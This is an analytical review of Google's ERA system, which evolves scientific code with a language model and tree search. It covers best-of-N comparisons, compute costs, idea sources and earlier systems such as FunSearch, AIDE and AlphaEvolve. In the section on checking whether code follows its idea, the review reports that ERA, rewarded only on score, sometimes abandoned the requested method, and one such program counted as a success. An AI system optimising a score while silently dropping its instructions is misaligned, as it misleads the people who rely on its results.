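The released search may also differ from the one Google ran. According to Google Research, the released version expands the tree one node at a time. Each zebrafish program takes more than three hours, so running 300 in sequence would take over five weeks. Google probably ran several at once. That would mean choosing the next program to rewrite before the latest scores were in, and Algorithm 1 doesn't cover that case.

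Even with all the code, nobody could reproduce the same tree, because the language model's output is random. A repeat search should still end with a similar score. In a reply citing the repeated single-cell searches, the ERA team put the variation between runs at around 5%. Other scientists can check the finished programs without repeating the search, but they may have to do some work first. In the first round of review, Referee 4 found that the programs wouldn't run as published.

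## What the search adds over repeated sampling, and what it costs

A language model's output is partly random, so the simplest way to use one is to ask for many programs, score them all and keep the best. This is called best-of-N, where N is the number of programs. It needs no tree or selection rule, and all N programs can run at the same time. ERA is only worth the added complexity if it finds better programs with similar compute.

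Suppose a good program needs five separate improvements, and the model has a one in 20 chance of making each of them in a given attempt. Only one independent attempt in 3.2 million (20⁵) will then contain all five. A search that keeps each improvement and builds on it needs about 20 rewrites per improvement, or 100 in total, even if it has to find them in a fixed order. But if a stronger model makes each improvement half the time, one attempt in 32 will contain all five, and best-of-1000 will easily find such a program. So the search should help most on tasks that are hard for the model, and very little on easy ones.

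### The Kaggle benchmark

The team developed ERA on 16 Kaggle "playground" competitions from 2023. These have fairly simple data, and entrants predict things like the price of a gemstone, the age of a crab or the yield of a blueberry field. The 16 come from that season's first 20 contests, and Aygün and colleagues don't explain why they left out the other four. They submitted each method's predictions to Kaggle, recorded the percentile on the public leaderboard (roughly, the share of entrants the method beat) and averaged the 16 results.

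Aygün and colleagues report that ERA with a plain prompt substantially beat both a single call to the model and the best of 1,000 calls. It also beat AIDE, an earlier system that searches a tree of programs with a language model. Adding advice to the prompt improved ERA's results substantially further. They tried two kinds of advice: general Kaggle tips, such as combining several models, and an instruction to write boosted decision trees from scratch.

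A boosted decision tree model is a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the ones before it. Most entrants in contests like these use a ready-made library such as XGBoost. Aygün and colleagues prompted ERA to rewrite the library's code, for example with a different way of choosing step sizes. One referee objected that no human data scientist would work like this and that the result would be hard to interpret. Aygün and colleagues replied that the standard libraries contain design choices made for the datasets of their time, and that ERA did better without them. That seems a fair answer, and a library rewritten for one kind of data could be useful outside Kaggle too.

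But best-of-1000 might also improve with the same advice, so we can't tell from the gain from advice what the search adds. Another referee asked for a comparison of tree search and best-of-1000 with both given the advice. Aygün and colleagues answered that they had run it, using summaries of the best human solutions as advice, and that tree search was still significantly better. They gave no figures, and the published paper doesn't include the comparison.

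The Kaggle results are weak evidence for other reasons too. The team tuned ERA on these same contests, whereas best-of-1000 has almost nothing to tune. The error bars in the paper's chart show how much each method's percentile varied between contests, so they don't show whether ERA would beat AIDE again if the experiment were repeated. Kaggle calculates the public leaderboard from only part of its test data and keeps the rest for the final ranking, because people can climb the public leaderboard by trial and error. If the public score guided ERA's search, as the paper seems to imply, the percentiles are somewhat inflated, though best-of-1000 would benefit in the same way.

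Another problem with the comparison to human entrants is that the model may have seen the test data or published solutions during training, since the contests date from 2023 and the model from 2025. Aygün and colleagues warned of this risk with newer Gemini models when defending their time-series results.

A referee described the single call and best-of-1000 as "weak baselines" and AIDE as outdated, and named three newer systems, Agent K, MLZero and AutoKaggle. Aygün and colleagues thought that MLZero and AutoKaggle had weaker results than ERA. They found Agent K much more impressive, with results similar to their own, but left a contest-by-contest comparison for later. They also said they had got better Kaggle results than those in the paper by combining several of ERA's programs and by showing the model related contests. So the benchmark doesn't establish that ERA is the best system for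 Kaggle, and they say that showing this was never the point of the paper.

### Best-of-1000 against ERA with five models

The referee who asked about advice also wanted a best-of-N test at equal cost on the paper's own tasks. If the gap were marginal, the referee wrote, it would be unclear why anyone should use the more complicated system. The first revision had no such test. After discussing it with the editor, Brenner added one on 30 April 2026 with results for two Gemini models. By publication in May, the test covered five models.

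The table gives the scores that Aygün and colleagues report on two tasks, with the gain from using ERA. One task is merging single-cell gene data from different laboratories, where a higher score is better. The other is forecasting flu, where the score is a kind of average error, so lower is better.

| Model | Gene data: best-of-1000 | ERA | Gain | Flu: best-of-1000 | ERA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
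| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.6306 | 0.6552 | 0.025 | 106.55 | 93.07 | 13.5 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.6129 | 0.6332 | 0.020 | 95.73 | 87.98 | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6502 | 0.6575 | 0.007 | 85.03 | 84.56 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.6740 | 0.6671 | −0.007 | 78.04 | 74.55 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6461 | 0.6641 | 0.018 | 92.39 | 72.70 | 19.7 |

Each score is the best of three repeats. Aygün and colleagues report that results typically vary between repeats by about 0.01 on the gene data and on the order of 1 on flu. If these figures are standard deviations, the difference between two best-of-three scores has about the same standard deviation. We would therefore take a gain seriously only if it is at least 0.02 on the gene data or a few points on flu.

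By this standard, ERA clearly helped both Gemini models and Mistral Medium on flu but made no detectable difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5's gain of 3.5 would be fairly convincing for another model, but the authors say GPT-5's results vary much more between repeats, without giving a figure.

The results on the gene data are less clear. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Medium just reach the threshold, the gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro falls slightly short, and the other two are within the noise. The average gain over the five models is 0.013, with a standard error of about 0.005, so the search probably helps on this task, though we can't be sure with which models. ERA also won nine of the ten comparisons, which would happen only about 1% of the time if each were a coin toss.

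A larger estimate of the noise would change this. The authors told a referee that scores varied by 5% between runs, which would be about 0.03 here, more than any of the gains on the gene data. The 5% seems to describe scores on the large held-out datasets, where some programs fail outright, while the comparison of the five models uses validation data. If so, the smaller estimate is the right one here, but a gain of 0.02 on validation data could easily disappear on the held-out data that scientists care about.

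Best-of-N had 1,000 programs, according to its name in the table, while ERA had only 128, according to the paper's methods section. ERA's prompts may be longer, because they contain an earlier program and its output, but best-of-N probably still used more compute, since it wrote and ran almost eight times as many programs. A gene-data program takes eight minutes on average, so 128 programs need about 17 hours of machine time and 1,000 need about 133. The referee therefore didn't get a test at equal compute, but the imbalance favours best-of-N, which makes ERA's clear wins more impressive.

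The imbalance helps best-of-N only modestly, because the best of many random draws improves slowly as their number grows. If scores follow a normal distribution, going from 128 attempts to 1,000 raises the best one by only about 0.6 standard deviations. Best-of-N is still faster with enough machines, because all 1,000 programs can finish in the time it takes to run the slowest, whereas ERA needs some results before it can choose what to rewrite.

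The five-model comparison also can't show that ERA needs a tree. Best-of-N gives the model no feedback, while ERA shows it an earlier program and its score. The comparison doesn't include a much simpler loop that always rewrites the best program so far, or a coding agent, which is a model that runs its own code, reads the errors and keeps revising. Either would also provide feedback and might achieve most of the gain.

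### Why GPT-5 gained so little

ERA loses only with GPT-5 on the gene data. Aygün and colleagues explain that GPT-5's independent attempts are already so good on this task that the choice of method isn't important, and they expect the same to happen on other tasks as models improve. Their explanation fits the arithmetic above and the scores, since GPT-5's best-of-1000 result is the highest in either gene-data column. But the loss is also small enough to be noise. A model whose results vary a lot benefits more from 1,000 draws than from 128, so a longer search might have reversed the loss.

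Newer models can still benefit from the search. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the state of the art when the paper came out, gained the most on flu forecasting and ended with the best score. Its independent attempts were worse than those of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it had more room to improve. How much the search helps seems to depend more on how good a model already is at the task than on how new it is.

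The choice of model can matter more than the search. On flu, GPT-5 with no search had an error of 78, compared with 93 for Gemini 2.5 Flash with ERA. Switching from Flash to GPT-5 reduced the error by 28.5 points, more than twice as much as adding ERA to Flash did. On the gene data the two changes were closer, at 0.043 for switching models and 0.025 for adding ERA. A better model is therefore worth trying as well as a longer search. The main experiments used Flash, so they probably understate what the same design can do with today's models.

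### Sudden jumps and levelling off

The best score in an ERA search rises in steps. The supplement lists every program's score for two searches, so readers can follow the best score as the tree grows.

| Programs written | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 500 | 700 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.756 | 0.779 | 0.801 | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.811 | 0.815 |
| Integrals | −14.6 | −6.72 | −4.30 | −4.28 | −2.09 | −0.88 | −0.85 |

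Large jumps tend to come from a change of method. In the satellite search, program 15 changed the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, and the best score rose from 0.485 to 0.632. Program 49 used a stronger pre-trained network, which added another 0.02. Program 77 was the first to pass the best published method in the team's comparison, at 0.762. More than 900 further programs added less than 0.05.

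The scoring method can also produce jumps. In the search on integrals, a badly wrong answer carries a large penalty and a correct one almost none, so the total score rises suddenly when a program starts to get a difficult integral right.

Aygün and colleagues told the referees that scores levelled off after 300 to 1,000 programs in all their studies. They added that when a model cannot easily raise the score, it tends to start cleaning up the code instead.

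The best score would level off somewhat even if the attempts were independent, because the thousandth attempt would have only a one in 1,000 chance of beating all the earlier ones. A run of 1,000 independent attempts would set a new best seven or eight times on average. The supplement's chart for the integrals labels 20 programs that raised the best score, which is far more than chance would produce and good evidence that ERA's programs build on one another.

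The integrals also show how hard it is to tell when a search has finished. From program 361 to program 686, the best score rose only from −2.10 to −2.07, so stopping would have been reasonable. Program 687 then removed more than half of the remaining shortfall. The winning programs for the satellite images and the zebrafish also came late, at 771 and 775, and in the best single-cell search an important new step appeared at program 429 out of 500. A limit of 300 programs would have missed all of these, so it is probably too low when programs take little compute to run.

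### The cost of a search

Aygün and colleagues report the average running time and number of tokens per program for each task. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Multiplying these averages by the number of programs gives the totals for a search. One machine-hour means one program running for an hour.

| Task | Programs | Tokens (millions) | Machine-hours | Processor |
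|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene data | 500 | 10 | 67 | Graphics |
| COVID-19 | 2,000 | 26 | 40 | Ordinary |
| Integrals | 1,000 | 230 | 25 | Ordinary |
| Satellite images | 1,000 | 10 | 273 | Graphics |
| Time series | 1,000 | 25 | 888 | Ordinary |
| Zebrafish | 775 | 19 | 2,480 | Graphics |

The zebrafish row counts programs only up to the winning one, so the full search cost more. The time-series row assumes that the published average comes from the team's search for one general forecasting program, which produced over 1,000 programs. The integrals used so many tokens because their prompt contained images, which the model had to read again for every program. Typing the integrals as text would probably have avoided most of those tokens.

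The gene-data search used 67 machine-hours but finished in about seven hours, so Google must have run nine or ten programs at once on average. A scientist with one graphics processor could repeat this search in about three days but would need more than three months to repeat the zebrafish search.

One search is only a small part of the computing behind the published results. The single-cell study compared 87 methods. The team ran three searches for each of 11 starting methods and at least one for each of the other 76, or at least 109 in total. At 500 programs per search, that comes to about 1.1 billion tokens and 7,300 hours of graphics processor time, which would take a single processor ten months. Google and many university computing centres can afford this, but a small laboratory would have to be more selective about which ideas to try.

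A referee also asked for the financial cost, which the authors don't give, but their figures show where the money goes. A COVID-19 program runs for about a minute on an ordinary processor, so the language model could easily account for most of the cost, and a cheap model like Gemini 2.5 Flash makes sense. For a zebrafish program, the model writes about 8,000 tokens, and the program then runs for over three hours on a graphics processor. A more expensive model would pay for itself in that case if it reached the same score with even slightly fewer programs.

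## How research ideas from papers and other AI tools enter the search

An ERA search tree contains only programs. Research ideas enter the search as text in the prompt that the language model receives each time it rewrites a program. To try another idea, the team changes this text and starts a new tree search. Aygün and colleagues describe combining many tree searches with different prompts as searching over ideas.

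ERA has no rule for choosing among ideas, so people decide which ones get a search tree. Within each tree, PUCT picks the next program. On the gene data, every search ran to the same length, however promising its idea looked. Information from one search reached another only when the team put it in a prompt.

The team added research ideas in four of the six scientific tasks. Most of the evidence comes from two of them, merging gene data and forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions.

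### Summaries of published papers

For the gene data, the team started from OpenProblems, a public benchmark with a leaderboard of published methods. In July 2025 it listed 19 methods, or 16 after merging those that implement the same idea. The team kept nine of the 16. It dropped six that use large pre-trained models, because they performed very poorly and had much more training data, and one that trains on cell types, because the benchmark uses cell types to compute the scores.

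Gemini 2.5 Pro then summarised the paper behind each method. The prompt specified a very short description and a short list of steps, and included the instruction "DO NOT mention the algorithm by name". Aygün and colleagues don't explain why, but the instruction probably makes the model less likely to simply call the published package.

The summary of BBKNN consists of one paragraph and four steps. For each cell, the program finds the most similar cells separately within each batch (a group of cells processed together, for example in one laboratory), then merges these lists of neighbours into one. The summary doesn't cover how to prepare the data. ERA's best program prepared it with ComBat, another published method, although ComBat was not in the prompt.

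Aygün and colleagues added two more starting points to the nine. One was TabVI, a method with a paper but no public code, and the other was a prompt with no research idea. They call all 11 the base methods.

### Short public descriptions

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention coordinates the COVID-19 Forecast Hub (CovidHub), which collects weekly forecasts from dozens of expert teams. Each team also publishes a short description of its model. The ERA team took eight of these descriptions, put "Use a" or "Use an" in front to make them instructions, and pasted them into the prompt. The template includes the description twice.

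One description begins "Use an autoregressive model with shared coefficients across locations". This model predicts admissions from the previous six weeks' numbers, after taking their fourth root so that the largest don't dominate. Other descriptions leave more to the language model. The one for UMass-gbqr, which uses boosted decision trees, is two sentences long and lists only broad kinds of input, such as recent activity and properties of the location.

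ERA's versions beat the original forecasts for six of the eight models, though on only three weeks of data. The two versions that lost lacked the outside data that the original models used. The team's selection rules should have excluded models that rely on such data, so these two comparisons are a little unfair to ERA.

### Recombination

Recombination starts from two programs that earlier searches have produced. It has three steps:

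1. The team takes the best program from each of two searches.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads both programs and explains the main principles on which they differ.
3. The team puts this explanation in the prompt for a new search and asks for a hybrid.

The prompt for the hybrid includes this request, in capitals:

> PLEASE CREATE AN ALGORITHM THAT USES THE BEST PARTS OF BOTH STRATEGIES

It also calls for a strategy that is "TRULY WONDERFUL" and scores higher than either parent. One referee liked this wording, but Aygün and colleagues do not report testing whether it helps.

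As printed, the prompt for the hybrid contains the explanation but not the two programs, so the model has to write the hybrid from a description. Because the explanation only has to cover how the programs differ, it could leave out a useful step that they share, although the model may well mention it anyway.

The team tried every possible pair of methods. The 11 base methods for the gene data make 55 pairs, and the eight COVID-19 models make 28. Computing time rises quickly because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of methods. Each search took 67 hours of graphics processor time, so the 55 gene-data pairs took about 3,700 hours. Twenty methods would make 190 pairs and take almost 13,000 hours.

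On the gene data, 24 of the 55 hybrids beat both parents, 22 beat one parent and nine beat neither. If recombination did nothing, a hybrid would be just another program from the same pool as its parents, and each of the three would be equally likely to be the best. About 18 hybrids would then beat both parents, and about 18 would beat neither. So 24 is only moderately better than chance, and the low number that beat neither parent is better evidence that recombination helps. The evidence is weaker than 55 independent tests would give, because each base method is a parent in ten pairs.

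This comparison also leaves out some failures. Aygün and colleagues averaged only the measurements that the hybrid and both parents completed, so running out of memory on a large dataset did not lower a hybrid's score. In the overall ranking, which counts a failed measurement as zero, seven hybrids scored below a control that does not merge the data.

For COVID-19, 11 hybrids beat both parents. The paper's main text gives the total as 26 hybrids, but its methods section gives 28, and the supplement lists all 28 in its manual checks. Two may have had no usable score. With either total, the share is about 40%, not far above the third we would expect by chance.

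Hybrids that combined different kinds of model did best. The most common parents of the successful hybrids were two simple models, the autoregressive model from the University of Massachusetts and a Carnegie Mellon model that forecasts from the same time of year in earlier years. The hybrid with the lowest error combined the Carnegie Mellon model with one that estimates how fast the disease is spreading. This combination makes sense because seasonal averages are stable but slow to reflect a new trend, while an estimate of current spread reacts faster but can overshoot.

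### Gemini Deep Research and AI co-scientist

The team also asked two AI tools for ideas: Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, and AI co-scientist, a Google system that proposes research hypotheses. In the Deep Research prompt for the gene data, the team explained the task, listed the metrics and warned about memory use. They told the tool not to use cell types and to prefer general software libraries to specialised packages, then asked for "10 highly novel and creative ideas" with detailed implementation notes.

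People read the proposals and removed one of those for the gene data. Gemini rewrote the rest in a standard format, with a description, a list of steps and notes on strengths and weaknesses. Each idea then went into the prompt of its own ERA search. This produced 21 more methods for the gene data, 9 from Deep Research and 12 from AI co-scientist. The Deep Research ideas included a diffusion model and a graph neural network, both much more complicated than ComBat.

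For COVID-19, the supplement lists ten ideas from Deep Research and four from AI co-scientist. One Deep Research idea was to combine genomic and wastewater data, and another was to simulate how the epidemic might respond to random shocks.

### Success by source

On the gene data, a method succeeded if it beat every published method on the OpenProblems leaderboard. On the COVID-19 data, a method had to beat the CovidHub ensemble, the official combination of the teams' forecasts, over a test period of only three weeks. The COVID-19 totals in the table come from the supplement's list of manual checks.

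| Source of the idea | Gene data | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Base methods | 6 of 11 | 1 of 8 |
| Recombination | 29 of 55 | 10 of 28 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 4 of 9 | 2 of 10 |
| AI co-scientist | 1 of 12 | 1 of 4 |
| Total | 40 of 87 | 14 of 50 |

On the gene data, the first three sources each succeeded about half the time, and with so few methods, the differences between them could easily be chance. AI co-scientist did clearly worse. If each of its 12 ideas had had an even chance of success, the probability of at most one succeeding would have been about 0.3%.

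The team ran three searches for each base method and kept the program that did best on validation data, which gave the base methods an advantage. Recombinations had the advantage of starting from what earlier searches had found. On COVID-19, 36% of recombinations succeeded, compared with 13% of base methods, but there were only eight base methods, so one more success would have doubled their rate.

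The table is also a poor way to compare the AI tools with the published literature, because the team asked Deep Research for highly novel ideas, while the published methods had already worked for someone. We expect new ideas to fail more often, and a few successes could still be valuable if they were much better than existing methods. But the best program on each task came from published methods, and Aygün and colleagues write that these gave the most successful results overall.

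### Checking whether the code follows the idea

ERA's score measures only how well a program does its task, so a rewrite that drops the idea in its prompt can still rank higher than one that uses it. The team therefore had experts read the code and judge whether it followed the instructions.

For the gene data, Aygün and colleagues published these judgements for the base methods. Of the 30 programs from searches that were given a method to follow, 28 passed. One of the two that failed was supposed to implement LIGER, which separates patterns shared by all batches from patterns specific to one batch, but it used ComBat instead. The other was supposed to implement Scanorama but called a package for a different published method.

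The model seems to fall back on ComBat. Two of the three searches with no advice also ended with ComBat, followed by a standard step that compresses the data. To compare the programs, the team used a Gemini model to turn their code into lists of numbers, with similar programs getting similar numbers. In the resulting chart, one LIGER program sits among the ComBat and no-advice programs. ComBat was also the best published method on the leaderboard, so it makes sense that a search that rewards only the score would end up there.

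The COVID-19 checks covered every source. All eight replications of CovidHub models passed, as did all ten Deep Research programs and 27 of the 28 recombinations. Of the four AI co-scientist programs, three followed their ideas only partially and one didn't follow its idea at all. In one case, the design included several kinds of model, including neural networks, but ERA replaced them with simpler models built with LightGBM, a library for boosted decision trees.

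The program that didn't follow its idea appears to be AI co-scientist's only success on COVID-19. The program's name refers to a graph neural network that tracks the disease across places and times, but ERA wrote a forecaster that uses LightGBM to predict from recent weeks. ERA also replaced the planned method for correcting the uncertainty ranges with a simpler one. If this program is the success, the result reflects well on ERA's code but doesn't support the idea that AI co-scientist proposed.

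The standard for passing was also fairly loose. The experts passed the two Deep Research programs with mock or simulated external data, and a third that used an invented record of public health policy. None of the three appears to be among the 14 winners.

Some hybrids also kept very little of one parent. One had a neural network as a parent, but the experts described the result as a collection of simple autoregressive models. It still passed, presumably because both the hybrid and the neural network average several models. "Recombination" therefore ranges from a real merger of two methods to one method with a detail borrowed from another.

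Aygün and colleagues don't publish such checks for the gene-data recombinations or the 21 ideas from AI tools, which together make up 76 of the 87 methods and 34 of the 40 winners. AI co-scientist's poor record on that task could be due to weak ideas, good ideas that ERA failed to implement, or programs that ran out of memory.

### How much comes from people

People had already published most of the ideas behind the winning programs. Base methods and their recombinations account for 35 of the 40 winners on the gene data and 11 of the 14 on COVID-19. Even the search with no advice, which also beat the leaderboard, produced a program close to a 2007 method that the model had probably seen in training.

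People also made the decisions between searches. They chose which published methods to include and which AI proposals to discard. They decided to recombine every pair of methods after reading the best BBKNN program and noticing that ERA had combined two existing methods by itself.

ERA's own contribution is easiest to see where it implemented a published method. On the gene data, its version beat the published one for eight of the nine methods. Its advantage remained after the team tuned the settings of the published programs, so ERA must have improved more than the settings. We don't know how much of the improvement required tree search, since the published comparisons with best-of-N don't settle this for the individual ideas.

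One referee of Aygün and colleagues' paper, who focused on the gene data, said the best program's combination of existing methods was not "the most creative approach" and wanted a completely different method that did much better. That is a fair criticism of any claim that ERA invents new science, but it matters less to a scientist who needs a better program. Many useful methods combine older ones. *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), written by someone who has built software in both fields, says that testing ideas, comparing methods and debugging take up much of the work. ERA can take over a large part of that work even if every idea comes from a person.

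The evidence that AI can also supply the ideas is much weaker. Only eight of the 35 ideas from AI tools succeeded across the two tasks, and one of those successes appears to come from code that didn't implement the idea. However, the Deep Research proposals came from a tool running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a stronger model would probably propose better ideas and implement more of the complicated ones.

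## How ERA compares with earlier systems that evolve code

ERA belongs to a line of work called code evolution, in which a computer repeatedly varies programs, scores them and builds on the better ones. John Koza set out the basic idea about three decades before ERA in *Genetic programming as a means for programming computers by natural selection* (1994). He argued that many problems amount to finding a program that gives the right output, and that a computer can find one by breeding programs. The ERA team calls a similar kind of problem a scorable task.

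Genetic programming starts with a population of random programs. The computer scores them and picks parents at random, favoring those with better scores. It makes children by changing a random piece of one parent or by swapping pieces between two. If one parent computes x · (y + 3) and the other computes x² − sin(y), swapping the last part of each gives x · sin(y) and x² − (y + 3). A typical run might breed 500 programs for 50 generations, or 25,000 in total. Early runs solved small problems, such as finding an equation that fits data, and Koza's group later evolved electronic circuits that matched patented designs.

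Most of the random changes made in genetic programming make a program worse, so the method needs many attempts and works best on short programs. Aygün and colleagues call genetic programming a foundation of ERA and see the language model as the key difference. A language model can replace a linear model with boosted decision trees and adjust the surrounding code to match, which random changes would almost never do.

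### Language models replace random changes

Lehman, Gordon and colleagues (2022) made this substitution in *Evolution through Large Models* (ELM). They trained a language model on code changes from GitHub and used it to rewrite Python programs that build simulated walking robots. To keep the collection of programs varied, ELM used a method called MAP-Elites. It sorted the programs into a grid by the robot's height, width and mass, kept the best program in each cell and picked programs to rewrite from random cells. ELM produced hundreds of thousands of working programs, but it aimed for a wide variety of robots rather than a single best one.

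Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023) did the same for crossover in *Language Model Crossover* (LMX). They listed several parents in a prompt, and the model continued the list with a child that resembled them. LMX worked on equations, sentences and Python code. It is a single step that fits into any evolutionary method, so it doesn't specify a selection rule or a number of programs.

### FunSearch

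Google DeepMind's FunSearch showed that this approach could find new mathematics (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2024, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*). In FunSearch, a person writes most of the program, and the language model rewrites one short function inside it.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points whose coordinates are 0, 1 or 2, with no three in a line, where lines can wrap around the edges. The goal is to find the largest such set. The evolved function gives every point a priority, and the fixed part of the program goes through the points in that order, adding each one that doesn't complete a line. The score is the number of points chosen. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest known before had 496. It also found rules for packing items into bins that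 did better than the standard ones.

FunSearch divides its programs among separate populations, called islands. For each prompt, it picks an island and usually two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code. It shows them to the model in order of score and asks for the next version. Every few hours, it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts them with good programs from the others.

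*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that FunSearch needed millions of samples from the language model, evolved at most 10 to 20 lines of code, and required tests that took no more than 20 minutes on one processor. FunSearch used small models and did not benefit from larger ones. It could not have evolved ERA's zebrafish programs, which run for hours.

### EoH, ReEvo and LLaMEA

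Three systems from 2024 needed far fewer programs. Evolution of Heuristics (EoH) evolves a short description of each idea together with its code, and chooses parents at random, favouring those with high ranks. It found good bin-packing rules with about 2,000 requests to the model. ReEvo shows the model two parents with different scores and has it explain why one is better before writing a child. It improved heuristics for six kinds of combinatorial problem, such as planning short routes. LLaMEA keeps only one parent at a time and evolves complete optimisation algorithms, some of which beat standard ones on a five-dimensional benchmark. ReEvo and LLaMEA each tested only about 100 programs in a typical run.

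Earlier systems had already run searches with hundreds or thousands of programs, but those programs were much smaller than the ones ERA evolves.

### AIDE

AIDE, from the company Weco AI, is the closest earlier system to ERA in design (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, *AIDE*, 2025). It writes complete machine-learning scripts and stores each one with its score in a tree.

AIDE first prompts the model for independent drafts, five by default. It then sometimes picks a script that crashed and has the model fix it, up to a limited number of times. Otherwise it has the model improve the best working script so far. The prompt also includes a summary of earlier attempts. A run has 20 steps by default, though users often allow many more. AIDE with the o1-preview model won medals in about 17% of the 75 Kaggle competitions in OpenAI's MLE-bench, more than the other systems in that study.

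AIDE therefore does roughly what ERA would do with its exploration bonus set to zero, apart from the drafts and the repairs. ERA's better result than AIDE on Kaggle is the paper's closest test of PUCT against a greedy rule, but it is confounded because the two systems use different prompts and the team had tuned ERA on the same contests. Aygün and colleagues credit ERA's win to its diverse tree, which lets it go back when a line of changes stops helping. But AIDE also keeps a tree, so the advantage must come from how ERA chooses programs or from something unrelated to the tree.

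### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, four months before the ERA preprint, and described it as a step from evolving single functions to evolving entire codebases (Google DeepMind, 2025). The user marks the parts of a program that may change and supplies a function that scores the result. The starting code can be crude but has to work, as Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* specifies.

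Each round has five steps:

1. AlphaEvolve samples a parent from its database, along with several other programs as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has supplied.
3. A language model proposes changes, usually as blocks of code to find and replace.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the changes and scores the new program.
5. It adds promising programs to the database.

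The database balances high scores against variety. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it does this with islands and MAP-Elites, and measures variety by traits such as program length and complexity. An unusual program therefore doesn't have to compete with the best one immediately. ERA doesn't protect unusual programs in this way within a tree.

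AlphaEvolve also reduces the computing needed to test programs. The user can set up a series of increasingly difficult tests, and a program reaches the next one only if it does well on those before. A final test on large data might have caught the ERA programs that later failed on the bigger gene datasets. AlphaEvolve can also optimise several scores at once. Novikov and colleagues used two models together, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many ideas and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. They report that thousands of samples are enough, and that using about 100 hours of computing on a single program is feasible.

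AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, which was found by a search program that AlphaEvolve wrote. The school method takes 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, so using it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

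Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve found a scheduling method that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average, and that it made an important piece of Gemini's code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

### ERA beside the other three

The table compares the systems as their developers first described them. The ERA column covers the six scientific tasks.

| | FunSearch | AIDE | AlphaEvolve | ERA |
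|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A complete machine-learning script | Marked code, up to hundreds of lines | A function or a complete program |
| Choice of parent | Random within an island, favouring high scores | Usually the best so far | Sampled for score and variety | Rank plus a bonus for rarely tried programs |
| Earlier code in the prompt | Usually two programs | One, with a summary of other attempts | A parent and several others | One program |
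| Programs per search | Millions | 20 by default | Thousands | 300 to 2,000 |
| Main uses | Mathematics, packing rules | Kaggle competitions | Mathematics, algorithms, Google's infrastructure | Analysis and forecasting of scientific data |

All four columns have the same loop and differ mainly in how the parent is chosen and in the kind of problem. ERA looks a little more like the island systems if we consider a whole study instead of one tree. Separate searches protect research ideas from one another, as islands do, and recombination later combines them, but only when people decide to do it.

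*Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* (Meyerson, Francon and colleagues, 2024) describes RHEA, a system that, like ERA, combines solutions from experts. RHEA first trains neural networks to imitate the experts' solutions, then evolves the networks. ERA instead combines written explanations of two programs, so the result is ordinary code that a scientist can read.

The AI Scientist also uses tree search, but for a much broader goal than ERA's. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how it proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes the paper. In the version usually called AI Scientist-v2, the tree search has four stages: a first working version, tuning, the main experiments, and tests that remove one component at a time. The best program from each stage is the starting point for the next. The team picked three of the system's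 papers and submitted them to a conference workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. One scored above the average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. ERA leaves the question and the write-up to the scientist, but its score is a much clearer test of success than a paper review.

### The novelty dispute

In the peer reviews that Nature published, several referees asked what was new about ERA. Referee 5 wrote that AlphaEvolve, FunSearch and ADAS, a system that designs arrangements of language-model calls, share "very similar abstractions" with it. The referee wanted a direct comparison if the authors thought their algorithm was better, and suggested using AlphaEvolve's tasks, such as mathematical constructions and job scheduling. If the main contribution was a set of new applications, the referee thought the paper needed a different framing.

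Referee 7 liked the paper more but found the choice of tree search "undermotivated", since the main reason for it seemed to be AlphaGo's success. This referee saw ERA as a descendant of ELM and LMX and rejected the preprint's claim that ERA generalises FunSearch, saying the two are different classes of search algorithm with different properties. Referee 3 considered the tree search new but did not find the results surprising in light of evolutionary computation. Referee 1 asked the authors to discuss EoH, ReEvo and LLaMEA.

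The authors conceded to Referee 1 that "the main novelty of this paper in our view is not algorithmic", though they still believed that tree search was new for this type of problem. They listed three main contributions: beating human performance on a wide range of scientific problems, turning descriptions of published methods into programs that often outperform the originals, and recombining methods into better ones. They also accepted Referee 7's objection about FunSearch and changed the text.

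ERA's authors did not provide the comparison with AlphaEvolve. They explained that different groups at Google had developed the two systems independently, AlphaEvolve mainly for mathematics and ERA for data science and scientific computing. They said the systems' performance was "largely similar" in internal tests, and that the AlphaEvolve team's preliminary results agreed. But they also told Referee 7 that ERA was more sample-efficient, meaning that it needed fewer programs, though they weren't ready to make a definitive statement. Both claims could be true if ERA reaches about the same score with fewer programs. The authors gave no figures for either claim, so outsiders can't check them.

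In their reply to Referee 5, Aygün and colleagues quoted a sentence they had added to the discussion, saying that more research was needed to decide between tree search and AlphaEvolve's approach. That sentence is not in the published discussion, where they write that AlphaEvolve is similar in spirit to ERA but lacks the exploration of ideas that scientific problems require.

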